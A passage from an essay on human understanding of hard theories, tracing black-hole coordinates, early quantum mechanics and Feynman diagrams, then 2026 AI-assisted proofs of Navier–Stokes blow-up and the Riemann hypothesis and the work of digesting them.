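| m | – | – | −1/3 | −1 |

With Schwarzschild's time coordinate, light slows to a stop as it approaches the radius, so nothing seems able to cross it. With Finkelstein's, infalling light passes straight through, while light aimed outward from exactly 2m stays where it is and light aimed outward from inside still moves inward. Things can therefore cross this sphere, now called an event horizon, in only one direction. A probe falling from far away toward an object with the sun's mass would get from 30 kilometres out to the horizon in about a fifth of a millisecond by its own clock.

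Finkelstein's coordinates still leave out part of Schwarzschild's solution. In 1960 Martin Kruskal, a plasma physicist at Princeton, and George Szekeres independently published coordinates that cover all of it. These coordinates, u and v, satisfy

u² − v² = e^(r/2m) × (r/2m − 1)

When r is 2m, the right side is zero, so the horizon is a pair of diagonal lines, u = v and u = −v. When r is 0, the right side is −1, which gives a curve, the singularity, where the curvature of spacetime really is infinite. Light moving directly towards or away from the centre always travels at 45° in a plot of v against u. No path can tilt further from the vertical than light does, so anyone looking at the plot can see that every path from inside the black hole ends at the singularity.

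The plot also showed regions that nobody had been looking for. *Necessitating Spacetime* (2023) explains that Schwarzschild's original coordinates cover only the outside of the black hole and Finkelstein's add the inside, while Kruskal's also include a second outside region and a "white hole", which things can leave but not enter. A wormhole joins the two outside regions, but nothing could get through it without travelling faster than light. A black hole that formed from a star would not have these extra regions.

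The physicist John Wheeler wrote Kruskal's paper. Gibbon, Cowley and colleagues (2017) recount in *Martin David Kruskal* that Kruskal had shown Wheeler the result a few years earlier, supposedly on a napkin. Wheeler submitted the paper under Kruskal's name without telling him, and Kruskal found out when the proofs arrived.

Kruskal's coordinates at first convinced only an influential minority, according to *The topology of Schwarzschild's solution and the Kruskal metric*, itself a dissenting paper. It quotes an objector who maintained that the inside of a black hole "is not physical space" because no signal could come back from it. *C. V. Vishveshwara (Vishu) On The Black Hole Trek* (2024) oversimplifies this history when it says the coordinates cleared up all the confusion at once.

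Roger Penrose introduced another kind of diagram in the 1960s. Kruskal's plot goes on forever, which is inconvenient because an event horizon depends on which light rays will eventually escape, and knowing that requires considering the infinite future. *Einstein for Everyone*, a University of Pittsburgh introductory course website, discusses an ordinary diagram of a black hole in which the horizon is always beyond the top edge, however far you extend the page. Penrose's diagrams shrink distant regions so that infinity fits on the paper, while light still travels at 45°. One way to do this is to replace each coordinate with its arctangent, which turns every number, however large, into an angle between −90° and 90°. Norton's *Conformal Transformations* compares the method to perspective drawing, which gives infinitely distant points a place in the picture.

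In 1965 Penrose proved that collapse leads to a singularity under fairly general conditions, even if the star isn't perfectly round. Before then, Einstein and others could dismiss singularities as results of assuming perfect symmetry. Penrose's key idea was the *trapped surface*, a closed surface from which even light aimed outward moves inward, as it does in the last row of the table. Senovilla and Garfinkle call his theorem and later singularity theorems the first real content of general relativity that Einstein had not foreseen in any way.

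### Who understood it then, and who learns it now

According to a well-known story, only three people once understood general relativity. In November 1919, after astronomers announced that starlight bends near the sun as Einstein had predicted, the physicist Ludwik Silberstein supposedly told Eddington that he must be one of the three. Eddington hesitated, then explained that he was trying to think who the third was. The astrophysicist Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar heard the story from Eddington and told it decades later, so the exact words are uncertain.

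The number is certainly wrong. By 1919 Johannes Droste had independently found Schwarzschild's solution, David Hilbert had lectured and published on the theory, and Willem de Sitter, Hermann Weyl and Klein had all discussed its cosmological solutions in detail with Einstein. Together with Einstein and Eddington, that makes seven. But none of the seven knew what happens at the Schwarzschild radius, which a good student today understands better than Einstein did. If understanding a theory includes foreseeing its characteristic consequences, this was a large gap in their understanding.

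Gibbon and colleagues write that introductory courses and textbooks now use Kruskal–Szekeres coordinates to explain black holes, so every student of general relativity knows them. *Gravitation* (2019) includes an exercise on deriving the metric in these coordinates. The Pittsburgh course explains black holes mainly with diagrams, and a student who can't solve the field equation could still learn from it why nothing gets out of a black hole.

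This is good evidence that many people can master a theory that once baffled experts, although the students in such courses have usually chosen physics and already done well in it.

### How similar are machine discoveries?

This history supports part of the argument that people can learn true principles. Physicists had a correct formula but were badly confused about what it meant. They overcame the confusion with better coordinates and diagrams, without having to become more intelligent. If an AI system had produced Schwarzschild's formula in 1916, people could have worked out its meaning in the same way.

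But the theory came from a person who could say why he believed it. Einstein started from the idea that someone in a freely falling lift can't feel gravity, and teachers still start there. Shalyt and colleagues stress that he built the theory from principles like this one rather than from data on Mercury's orbit. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that viewing creativity as data compression can't account for general relativity, because Einstein had so little data. An AI that worked by compressing data might reach the same predictions without anything like the falling lift, and people would have to find such an idea themselves.

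Hassabis has suggested testing an AI by training it only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity. A network that only predicted how planets move and how starlight bends would not help people understand gravity much. Shalyt and colleagues would ask whether the system could invent principles similar to Einstein's, which is a better test if the aim is a theory people can learn.

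The mathematics also existed already. Grossmann could look up Ricci and Levi-Civita's paper, and by 1910 a German textbook covered the geometry of curved surfaces and spaces in more than 700 pages. Physicists found the subject hard, but other people had learned it before them and could teach it. If an AI invented its own mathematics, there might be no such people.

Einstein could also answer questions, and did so at length in letters to de Sitter and Klein. He could explain his assumptions better than anyone, but his answers about the Schwarzschild radius were misleading from 1922 to 1939, and others had to correct them. Without an author to ask, people would find it harder to learn why they should believe a theory, but perhaps not much harder to work out what follows from it.

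The biggest difference may be that general relativity is so short. Shalyt and colleagues suggest that physics has many compact laws because events at very different sizes or energies often have little effect on one another, so physicists can study one scale at a time. They warn that this separation often fails in chemistry and biology. We can't infer from general relativity whether people could learn a principle that needs a million separate details.

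The history of general relativity gives some idea of how long understanding can take. Physicists took 44 years to get from Schwarzschild's formula to coordinates that cover the whole solution, and for much of that time most of them didn't realise they had misunderstood it.

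## Quantum mechanics: a theory people can use but do not agree on

Physicists eventually agreed on what Schwarzschild's formula means, but they still disagree about the meaning of quantum mechanics, the theory of atoms and smaller things, after a century of daily use. In 1925 and 1926 they found two sets of equations that gave correct answers before anyone could say what the equations described.

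### Tables of numbers

An atom gives off light when it drops from a higher energy to a lower one, and each drop produces light of a particular frequency. In 1913 Niels Bohr explained the frequencies of hydrogen by supposing that its electron moved in fixed orbits around the nucleus. His model didn't work for atoms with more electrons. In the summer of 1925 Werner Heisenberg, who was 23, gave up on orbits, which nobody could observe, and tried to build a theory from the frequency and brightness of the light.

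Each of these quantities belongs to a pair of states, so they form a table. Row 3, column 1 has the number for the drop from state 3 to state 1. Heisenberg needed a way to multiply two such tables, and he took it from a rule about how frequencies add. In hydrogen, the drop from state 3 to state 2 gives light of 457 trillion cycles per second, and the drop from state 2 to state 1 gives 2,466 trillion. The direct drop from state 3 to state 1 gives the sum, 2,923 trillion.

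So to fill in row 3, column 1 of the product, Heisenberg considered every route from state 3 to state 1 through some state in between. For each route he multiplied the first table's number for the first leg by the second table's number for the second leg, then added up the results. Aitchison, MacManus and Snyder (2008), in *Understanding Heisenberg's 'magical' paper of July 1925*, quote him as calling this rule "almost necessary". It has an odd consequence, which two small tables are enough to show:

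| A | B | AB | BA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 1 | 1 0 | 2 1 | 1 1 |
| 0 1 | 1 1 | 1 1 | 1 2 |

In AB, the top row of A and the left column of B give a top left number of 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2. In BA, the top row of B and the left column of A give 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. The order of multiplication therefore matters, which is never true of ordinary numbers. Heisenberg called this a "significant difficulty".

Heisenberg's professor at Göttingen, Max Born, was less worried. He recalled that one morning around 10 July he recognised the rule as matrix multiplication, which he had learned as a student (quoted in Fedak and Prentis, 2009, *The 1925 Born and Jordan paper “On quantum mechanics”*). Arthur Cayley had published it in 1855. Heisenberg later admitted that he hadn't known what a matrix was. As with general relativity, the mathematics already existed, but the physicist who needed it had to learn about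 it from someone else.

Born then found that the matrices for an electron's position, q, and momentum, p, should satisfy

pq − qp = (h/2πi) 1

where h is Planck's constant, i² = −1, and **1** is the matrix with 1s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere. He had partly guessed this, and his student Pascual Jordan proved the missing part within days. No finite matrices can satisfy the equation. The diagonals of AB and BA above both add up to 3, and the two totals are equal for any pair of finite square matrices. The diagonal of the difference therefore adds up to zero, but the diagonal on the right doesn't. The tables for position and momentum have to go on forever, which makes them hard to picture as properties of an electron.

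The physicist Steven Weinberg, who won a Nobel Prize for a quantum theory of two of nature's forces, wrote that he had tried several times to read Heisenberg's paper and had never understood the reasons for its mathematical steps. He called it "pure magic". Aitchison and colleagues blame much of the difficulty on calculations that Heisenberg left out. Weinberg still mastered the theory, so people can understand a discovery even if they cannot follow how its discoverer reached it.

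### Waves, and a quarrel over pictures

In January 1926 Erwin Schrödinger published a theory that looked completely different. He described an electron by a wave, ψ, which in one dimension satisfies

−(h²/8π²m) ψ″ + Vψ = Eψ

Here m is the electron's mass, V its potential energy, E its total energy, and ψ″ the rate at which the slope of ψ changes. Suppose the electron is in a box of length L, with V zero inside and ψ zero at the walls. Like a guitar string, ψ must then fit a whole number of half-wavelengths between the ends, so its wavelength is 2L/n for some whole number n. Louis de Broglie had already proposed that a particle's momentum is h divided by its wavelength. That makes the momentum nh/2L, and since energy is momentum squared over 2m,

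E = n²h²/8mL²

The electron can have 1, 4 or 9 times the lowest energy, and so on, but nothing in between. Bohr had to assume that an electron has only certain energies, whereas here they follow from the requirement that the wave fit its box. Physicists also knew differential equations better than matrices, according to San José State University.

Schrödinger had known about Heisenberg's theory. According to MacTutor's *Wave versus matrix mechanics*, he wrote that he felt "discouraged not to say repelled" by its difficult algebra and by the impossibility of visualising it. Heisenberg told his colleague Wolfgang Pauli that what Schrödinger wrote about visualising was "trash".

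That October Schrödinger visited Bohr in Copenhagen, and they argued for days. Schrödinger thought it was nonsense to say that electrons jump between orbits. If a jump is gradual, the electron's frequency should change on the way, so the atom could not give off light of one sharp frequency. If it is sudden, he asked, how does the electron move during the jump? Bohr granted all this, but replied that it proved only that people can't visualise the jump. Their concepts, he said, come from everyday experience, which doesn't include the inside of an atom.

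Schrödinger's waves were also hard to visualise. For two electrons, the wave function ψ depends on six coordinates, three for each, so it isn't a wave in ordinary space. *The early years of quantum mechanics and Heisenberg’s contributions (to 1927)* quotes a verse, written at the time, whose author praises Schrödinger's calculations and then asks, "Just what does psi really mean?" Born proposed in 1926 that the square of ψ's size gives the probability of finding the electron at a place. This gave physicists a way to use ψ, but they could still disagree about what it was.

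### Two theories that agree

Schrödinger published a proof in March 1926 that the two theories agree. Part of it is easy. In wave mechanics, q means "multiply ψ by x", and p means "take the slope of ψ and multiply it by h/2πi". The slope of xψ is ψ + xψ′, where ψ′ is the slope of ψ, so

pqψ − qpψ = (h/2πi)(ψ + xψ′ − xψ′) = (h/2πi)ψ

This is Born's equation. Heisenberg's tables can be recovered by choosing a set of standing waves, such as those in the box. The number in row n, column m of the table for q is how much of wave n appears when q is applied to wave m. Heisenberg considered this the best thing about Schrödinger's theory.

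The full proof may have been less solid than physicists thought. Muller (1997) argues in *The Equivalence Myth of Quantum Mechanics* that it was flawed and that the theories were not yet equivalent in 1926. On this view, summarised in *Why were two theories (Matrix Mechanics and Wave Mechanics) deemed logically distinct*, the first sound proof came from the mathematician John von Neumann in 1932. Hanson (1961) objected instead, in *Are wave mechanics and matrix mechanics equivalent theories?*, that the 1926 proofs concerned only two methods of calculation, so they could not show that two theories of the physical world were the same.

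According to an account published by the National Academies, the dispute grew fiercer after the proof because the two sides now disagreed only about what the mathematics meant.

Paul Dirac's *A new notation for quantum mechanics* (1939) introduced a notation that made it easier to use both theories at once, and physicists still use it. He wrote a state as |ψ⟩, called a ket, and its mirror image as ⟨ψ|, called a bra. A bra and a ket together make a bracket, ⟨φ|ψ⟩, a number that measures how much two states overlap. The value of Schrödinger's wave at x is ⟨x|ψ⟩, and the number in row n, column m of Heisenberg's table for q is ⟨n|q|m⟩.

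The notation also has a useful trick. For a complete set of states k, the sum of |k⟩⟨k| over all of them equals 1, so a physicist can insert it anywhere. Inserting it between A and B gives

⟨n|AB|m⟩ = Σₖ ⟨n|A|k⟩⟨k|B|m⟩

which is Heisenberg's multiplication rule. A student can now get in one line what took Heisenberg a leap of imagination. But Bohr and Schrödinger could both have written |ψ⟩ without agreeing on what it stood for.

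### Feynman diagrams

Quantum electrodynamics, the quantum theory of light and electric charge, was much harder to calculate with. In this theory, two electrons repel each other by exchanging *virtual photons*, particles of light that exist only briefly. The electrons can exchange any number of photons in many different ways, and each way adds a term to the calculation. In the 1930s, one of Heisenberg's students tried to include just the first round of corrections and ended up with hundreds of terms.

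Richard Feynman invented his diagrams to keep track of these terms. Kaiser, in *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams*, explains how to turn one into a formula. Each part stands for an *amplitude*, a number whose squared size gives a probability:

- A straight line from x to y stands for an electron travelling between those points and contributes a factor B(x,y).
- A wavy line stands for a photon doing the same and contributes C(x,y).
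- A vertex, where a wavy line meets two straight ones, stands for an electron emitting or absorbing a photon. It contributes eD, where e is the electron's charge and D keeps track of its spin.

Suppose an electron bounces off an electromagnetic field at point 0. The simplest diagram has one vertex and contributes eD. In the next simplest, the electron emits a virtual photon at point 1, meets the field at 0 and reabsorbs the photon at 2. The diagram has three vertices, two electron lines and one virtual photon line, so its formula is

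e³ ∫ D B(1,0) D B(0,2) D C(1,2)

The integral sign means adding up the result for every place and time at which these events could happen. The next round has seven diagrams. Each extra virtual photon adds two vertices, and with them a factor of e², or about 1/137, so physicists can stop after a few rounds. Many of the integrals come out infinite, and physicists have to remove the infinities by a separate procedure called renormalisation.

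In his Nobel lecture, Feynman described how he realised what his methods of calculation could do. At a meeting in 1949, physicists were arguing over a calculation by Murray Slotnick, who had worked out how an electron scatters off a neutron under two versions of a theory of nuclear forces. Feynman worked out both versions that evening to check his methods. When they compared answers the next day, Slotnick told him that his own calculation had taken six months. Slotnick had solved only the limiting case in which the neutron barely deflects the electron, while Feynman's formula covered any deflection. Feynman set the deflection to zero and got Slotnick's answers.

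The comparison is a little unfair, because Feynman had spent years developing his methods, and the diagrams were only one part of them. He also couldn't yet derive all his rules from the accepted theory. He trusted them because they had given the right answer on every problem he had checked.

### How the diagrams spread

Other physicists found the diagrams difficult. Kaiser reports that in the winter of 1950 a graduate student and two postdoctoral researchers exchanged letters to work out why they kept getting different answers to the same calculation. Freeman Dyson, a young colleague of Feynman's, had already published step-by-step rules for using the diagrams and derived them from the theory.

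The diagrams spread mostly through personal teaching. Dyson taught them to the other young researchers at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, who then took jobs elsewhere and taught their own students and colleagues. This group wrote more than four-fifths of the articles that used the diagrams in the main American physics journal between 1949 and 1954. All but two of the 114 authors had learned from someone in Dyson's network or had dealt directly with Feynman. More than 80 per cent were still in training when they started using the diagrams, and most older physicists never switched to them.

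Physicists had great difficulty learning to use Feynman diagrams without a teacher. One of Dyson's first pupils advised a student at the University of Pennsylvania to change his dissertation topic or leave graduate school, because nobody nearby could teach him the diagrams. Soviet physicists hardly used them until the mid-1950s, when they could meet American physicists again.

Kaiser counts only people who published, so he would miss anyone who learned from the articles and wrote nothing. His figures are still strong evidence that clear written rules were not enough to learn from, even for trained physicists. If an AI system invented a notation and wrote a complete manual for it, people might also need a teacher, and at first no person could teach it.

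The people who learned the diagrams also used them for different things. Fewer than a fifth of those articles used them for the precise calculations Feynman and Dyson had in mind. More than half were about nuclear particles, where the number corresponding to 1/137 is somewhere between 7 and 57. Each extra exchange then makes a term bigger instead of smaller, so it makes no sense to leave out the terms with more exchanges. In 1951 Feynman warned Enrico Fermi not to believe "any calculation in meson theory which uses a Feynman diagram".

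Physicists kept drawing Feynman diagrams anyway, but for over 20 years even those fluent in the notation disagreed about what it was good for. Some used the diagrams as pictures of collisions, to sort the new particles coming out of accelerators. Geoffrey Chew's group at Berkeley hoped to use them to build a new theory that would replace the one Dyson had derived them from. In 1973, physicists finally found a theory of the strong nuclear force in which calculating with the diagrams was sometimes justified.

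### The part that did not resolve

In a 1964 lecture at Cornell, Feynman remarked that he could safely say nobody understands quantum mechanics. He shared a Nobel Prize for his work on it the following year, so he didn't mean that nobody could use it.

An electron might have an amplitude of 0.6 for being on the left of a box and 0.8 for being on the right. Squaring these gives probabilities of 36 and 64 per cent, and experimenters who measure many such electrons find those proportions. But they find each electron on one side only, and nothing in Schrödinger's equation determines which side. If we apply the equation to the measuring device as well, we get a combination of a device that reads "left" and one that reads "right". Physicists call this the *measurement problem*, and interpretations of quantum mechanics are largely attempts to deal with it.

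The journal *Nature* e-mailed more than 15,000 researchers in 2025 to ask which interpretation they thought best, and also invited people attending a centenary meeting. Gibney (2025), in *What does quantum mechanics say about reality?*, reports the answers of the 1,101 who replied. The most popular were:

| Interpretation | Share | What happens in a measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | 36% | The electron has no definite position until someone measures it |
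| Epistemic | 17% | ψ is only information, which the result updates |
| Many worlds | 15% | Both results happen, in different branches of the universe |
| Pilot wave | 7% | The electron was on one side all along, guided by a wave |
| Spontaneous collapse | 4% | ψ settles on one side by itself, under a modified equation |
| Relational | 4% | The result holds only relative to whatever interacted with the electron |

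Only about 7 per cent of the people *Nature* contacted replied, and those who care about interpretation were probably more likely to do so. The exact shares are therefore unreliable, but the disagreement is too wide to be explained by who replied. Only 24 per cent of respondents thought their favourite interpretation was correct. Asked what ψ is, 47 per cent called it a mathematical tool, 36 per cent said it represents reality at least in part, and 8 per cent said it describes a person's beliefs. Even supporters of Copenhagen were split, with 29 per cent taking ψ to be real and 63 per cent taking it to be information.

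Younger physicists don't seem to be settling the matter either. CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) found a variety of views among respondents at every career stage. 86 per cent of respondents thought it valuable to look for a physical or intuitive interpretation of the mathematics.

People disagree partly because no interpretation can keep everything they find natural. In the 1960s John Bell proposed a test using pairs of particles. Experimenters have since run it many times, and Gibney explains that the results rule out any account in which particles have definite properties before measurement and only their immediate surroundings influence them. Pilot-wave theory allows influences from farther away, while many Copenhagen supporters deny that particles have definite properties before measurement. Most experiments can't show which interpretation is right, because all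 the interpretations predict broadly the same results.

### Which tests of understanding the theory passes

People can apply quantum mechanics to new cases, and engineers have used it to design computer chips and medical scanners. People can also foresee its consequences without doing the full calculation, which is de Regt and Dieks's test of whether a theory is intelligible. In the formula for the electron in a box, halving the box's width L makes every energy four times as large. A very small crystal should therefore give off bluer light than a larger one of the same material, because bluer light carries more energy. Chemists see this in crystals they make, called quantum dots.

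Quantum mechanics is weakest at explanation. Physicists can use it to explain why an atom gives off light of only certain colours, but they don't agree on why a measurement has a single result.

I think the question about measurement is worth asking, even though people have managed without an answer. Understanding the theory may not require one. Isaac Newton couldn't say how gravity acts across empty space, yet eighteenth-century astronomers understood a great deal about why planets move as they do. By that standard, physicists understand quantum mechanics well. But it was still worth asking how gravity acts, and Einstein's answer was a better theory.

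Disagreement also does not prove that nobody understands the theory. If the many-worlds interpretation is correct, Hugh Everett understood measurement when he proposed it in 1957, and the difficulty since then has been convincing everyone else. Physicists may also lack an explanation because the theory is incomplete, not because the explanation is beyond human ability. Three-quarters of the respondents expected a more complete theory to replace quantum mechanics.

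This case is mainly evidence that people can use a notation fluently without understanding the principle behind it. Physicists have been fluent in quantum mechanics for generations, yet most of those who replied to *Nature* were not convinced by their own account of it. The case is weaker evidence that some principles can't be learned at all.

### What the two histories can show

In 1939 Arthur Eddington imagined a man who studies sea life using a net with two-inch holes and concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long. We may make the same mistake when we draw conclusions about theories from the history of science. Until recently, every theory came from a human mind, so any theory that no human could produce is missing from the record.

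If people could grasp only one true theory in a thousand, they could probably still grasp nearly all the theories they have invented, because those are the ones they were able to think of. Their record would look much the same if they could grasp every true theory, so successes like general relativity don't show how many true theories people could grasp.

The best reply is that people can invent a theory without understanding it. Heisenberg wrote down his multiplication rule without knowing what a matrix was, and disliked its main consequence. Einstein completed general relativity but misunderstood what it implies about the Schwarzschild radius. Feynman used rules he couldn't derive. Because people have discovered some theories before understanding them, human discovery excludes fewer hard-to-understand theories than the objection assumes. Those theories could have stayed baffling, but people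 came to understand general relativity and most of quantum mechanics.

This reply shows that a theory's initial strangeness, even to its author, is a poor reason to think people will never understand it. The reply does not extend to theories that no person could have written down. Heisenberg was confused about where his reasoning had led, but he took each step himself and had some reason for it. His theory's central equation is also short enough that it appears on Born's gravestone. An AI system's result may have neither advantage. Answering the objection would require evidence about results that people did not produce.

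## Machine-written proofs and the work of understanding them

Two proofs appeared in the autumn of 2026 in which AI systems took many of the decisive steps. On 8 September OpenAI published a proof about the motion of fluids, and on 20 November Alpöge announced his and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Both problems are among the seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars each since 2000. Computers soon confirmed both proofs, but mathematicians still had to work out why the arguments succeed.

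### A fluid that reaches infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids, and engineers use them to design aircraft. With density and viscosity set to 1, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − Δu = f and ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each place and time, p is its pressure, and f is any outside force, such as the push of a propeller. The first two terms give the acceleration of a bit of fluid as it moves. The term −Δu describes viscosity, which evens out differences in speed. The second equation means the fluid can't be compressed.

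The prize question is whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call blow-up. The official problem allows an outside force, as long as it is smooth. Without that condition, the question would be easy, because anyone could choose a flow that blows up, put it into the left side of the first equation, and call the result the force. But that force would normally become infinite too. The hard part is finding a flow for which the enormous terms on the left cancel precisely enough to leave a smooth force.

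OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's agents found such a flow. OpenAI started them on 1 September after hearing rumours of other people's progress, and this led to a dispute over credit. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes and passed useful ideas between groups. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once and produced a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model took 17 more hours to write and check a version in Lean.

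The proof shows that a fluid that starts at rest can blow up under a smooth force while its energy stays finite. It does not settle whether a fluid can blow up without any force. Even setting aside the model's weights, the process that produced the proof is hard to follow, because the agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on the problem.

Specialists also struggled with the resulting 166-page paper. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University who uses AI in his research, complains that the paper doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the proof. On 11 September he and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published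 a statement criticising "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. But few people doubted the result, because the Lean code compiled.

Some of the difficulty came from bad writing. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who was working on similar problems with Alpöge and several AI models, called OpenAI's paper terribly written. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that he also apologised for one of his own papers with Alpöge, which he described as "AI slop". A proof that is hard to follow because its author rushed may become much clearer once someone rewrites it.

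### A shrinking vortex and its waves

Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren, mathematicians at Fudan University in Shanghai, did that rewriting. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) explained the first half of the proof in September, and *Part II* (2026) covered the rest in November.

The flow is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches out as it shrinks towards a point. Lei and Ren describe its size with a length λ, which at the middle of the vortex is the square root of the time left before the blow-up. The other quantities depend on λ and on a fixed number δ, which is less than 1/200:

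| Property of the core | Proportional to |
|---|---|
| Width | λ |
| Length | λ^(1−δ) |
| Speed | λ^(−1−δ) |
| Energy | λ^(1−3δ) |

The last row follows from the other three, because energy is proportional to volume (width² × length) times speed squared. When the time left falls to a millionth of what it was, λ falls to a thousandth. The core then spins more than 1,000 times as fast, but it contains so little fluid that its energy has fallen by a factor of at least 900. The speed can therefore become infinite without infinite energy.

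The vortex satisfies the equations almost exactly without an outside force, except in a ring-shaped region around its core. Momentum has to move across this region to keep the vortex going, and the amount required grows without limit. An outside force would have to become infinite to supply it.

The proof uses waves instead. Suppose the fluid moves outwards with speed cos φ and around the axis with an extra speed of cos φ, where φ runs through many cycles. Each speed averages zero, but their product, cos² φ, averages ½. The fluid rotates faster than usual when it moves outwards and slower when it moves inwards. Momentum therefore travels outwards with no net outward flow of fluid.

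It takes hardly any outside force to produce the waves, because the vortex is unstable. Its neighbouring layers move at different speeds, which makes a suitable small ripple grow by itself until viscosity damps it out. As the vortex shrinks, one set of waves after another grows and decays.

The waves can't carry momentum in every direction, however. The momentum a wave carries depends on the square of its height, so a stronger wave carries more momentum but never in the opposite direction. Lei and Ren use two families of waves with different directions, which together can only carry momentum in directions between those two. Part I is largely about designing a vortex for which the direction of the missing momentum always falls in that range.

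This leaves small errors, which can point in any direction. The proof corrects them by slightly changing the waves that are already there. If a wave of height 10 carries 10² = 100 units of momentum, a wave of height 10.1 carries 102.01 and a wave of height 9.9 carries 98.01. Changing the height by 0.1 can therefore add or remove 2 units, with an error of only 0.01. Repeating such corrections leaves a force that stays smooth right up to the blow-up.

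Someone who knows only this outline can say why the proof needs waves and why a stable vortex would not work. Gómez-Serrano felt he had learned less than that from the original paper.

Lei and Ren claim no original mathematical contribution, but they introduce a simpler model to explain the core of the vortex. They also match all the missing momentum in one step, whereas OpenAI's paper first matches only the largest part. Their readable version spans two papers and more than 280 pages, which makes it much longer than the original.

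The mathematicians Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026) have investigated what the blow-up depends on. In *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*, they prove that a class of nearly symmetrical flows can't blow up if the force is *analytic* in space. This is a stricter condition than smoothness, because an analytic force is determined everywhere by its behaviour near any one point. Their results suggest that this kind of blow-up needs a force that is smooth but not analytic. They also deduce three properties of OpenAI's flow that OpenAI's paper doesn't state in that form. They understood the structure of OpenAI's construction well enough to derive something new from it, although they did not verify it.

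### The gap between a paper and its Lean code

Lean checked OpenAI's code but not its paper. The difference is easy to overlook because the code is supposed to be a translation of the paper. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a simple example of what can go wrong. They gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The theorem is true, but the proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). The chatbot's code used the correct factorisation, so Lean accepted it even though the original proof was wrong.

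They found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in the paper limits how large the solution of an equation can be, based on how rapidly the input varies. To control a given number of derivatives of the solution, the paper's version requires four more derivatives of the input, while the closest result in the Lean code requires five more and sums a different series in its proof. The paper and the code also give different bounds for an effect of pressure and reach them by different arguments.

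Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. The difference between four and five derivatives probably doesn't affect the theorem, because the functions are smooth and so have derivatives of every order. But it does matter to someone trying to learn from the paper, who might assume that Lean had checked each lemma as printed, when it had checked a slightly different version.

They also argue that no algorithm could faithfully translate every mathematical text into Lean. It's still possible to compare a particular paper with its code, as they did with a chatbot's help. Someone has to do this, because compiling the code won't reveal a mismatch.

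### The Riemann hypothesis

Carl Friedrich Gauss found a way to estimate how many primes there are up to a given number. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, gives the figures for a million: there are 78,498 primes, and Gauss's method predicts about 78,627. Bernhard Riemann related such errors to the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

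The sum makes sense only for some values of s, but the function can be extended to other complex numbers in a standard way. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros lie on the *critical line*, where the real part of s is ½. If he was right, the error in estimating the number of primes up to N never gets much bigger than the square root of N, which is 1,000 when N is a million.

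Alpöge announced his proof in a four-page note with a link to the Lean code, and promised a proper explanation later. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes much of the note. Alpöge says he chose the approach, based on an analogy with a simpler problem, and Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he admitted to limited mastery of some of the mathematics, especially higher-rank automorphic forms, which are highly symmetric functions.

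Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, certified both the statement and the proof on 21 November. Their members had used several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proven to reject any incorrect proof. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) adds that the theorem in the code exactly matched the statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib. Andrew Sutherland of MIT separately confirmed that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. The code also proves a generalised version of the hypothesis for a family of related functions.

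The Clay Institute's rules for its prize require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. In early December, IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the institute had not decided whether to award the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, noted that the rules date from before AI and said he expected understanding the proof to take time.

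Maynard was "98 or 99 percent certain" of the proof before the checks were complete, according to a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. He later said he was "super excited" that someone had solved the problem, but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand.

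Conrad's objection is reasonable if the point of a proof is to explain. But releasing the code let other people check the proof within a day and start looking for the ideas in it. Working alone, Alpöge might have needed years to master the argument.

Alessandro Masullo, whose doctoral thesis Conrad had supervised, released a different proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same day. Masullo had worked on it without AI for almost 12 years, and the unfinished manuscript is 940 pages long. Conrad considers it credible and sees no major gaps, though Masullo says it isn't fit to submit. If it holds up, the Riemann hypothesis will have a human proof, whether or not anyone ever understands Claude's.

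### Digesting a proof

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, uses the term *proof digestion* for the work of turning a correct proof into something people understand. It has roughly six parts:

1. Confirm that the proof establishes the intended statement.
2. Find the key idea.
3. Reorganise the argument around it.
4. Name the concepts that do the work.
5. Shorten the proof.
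6. Extract a method that people can use elsewhere.

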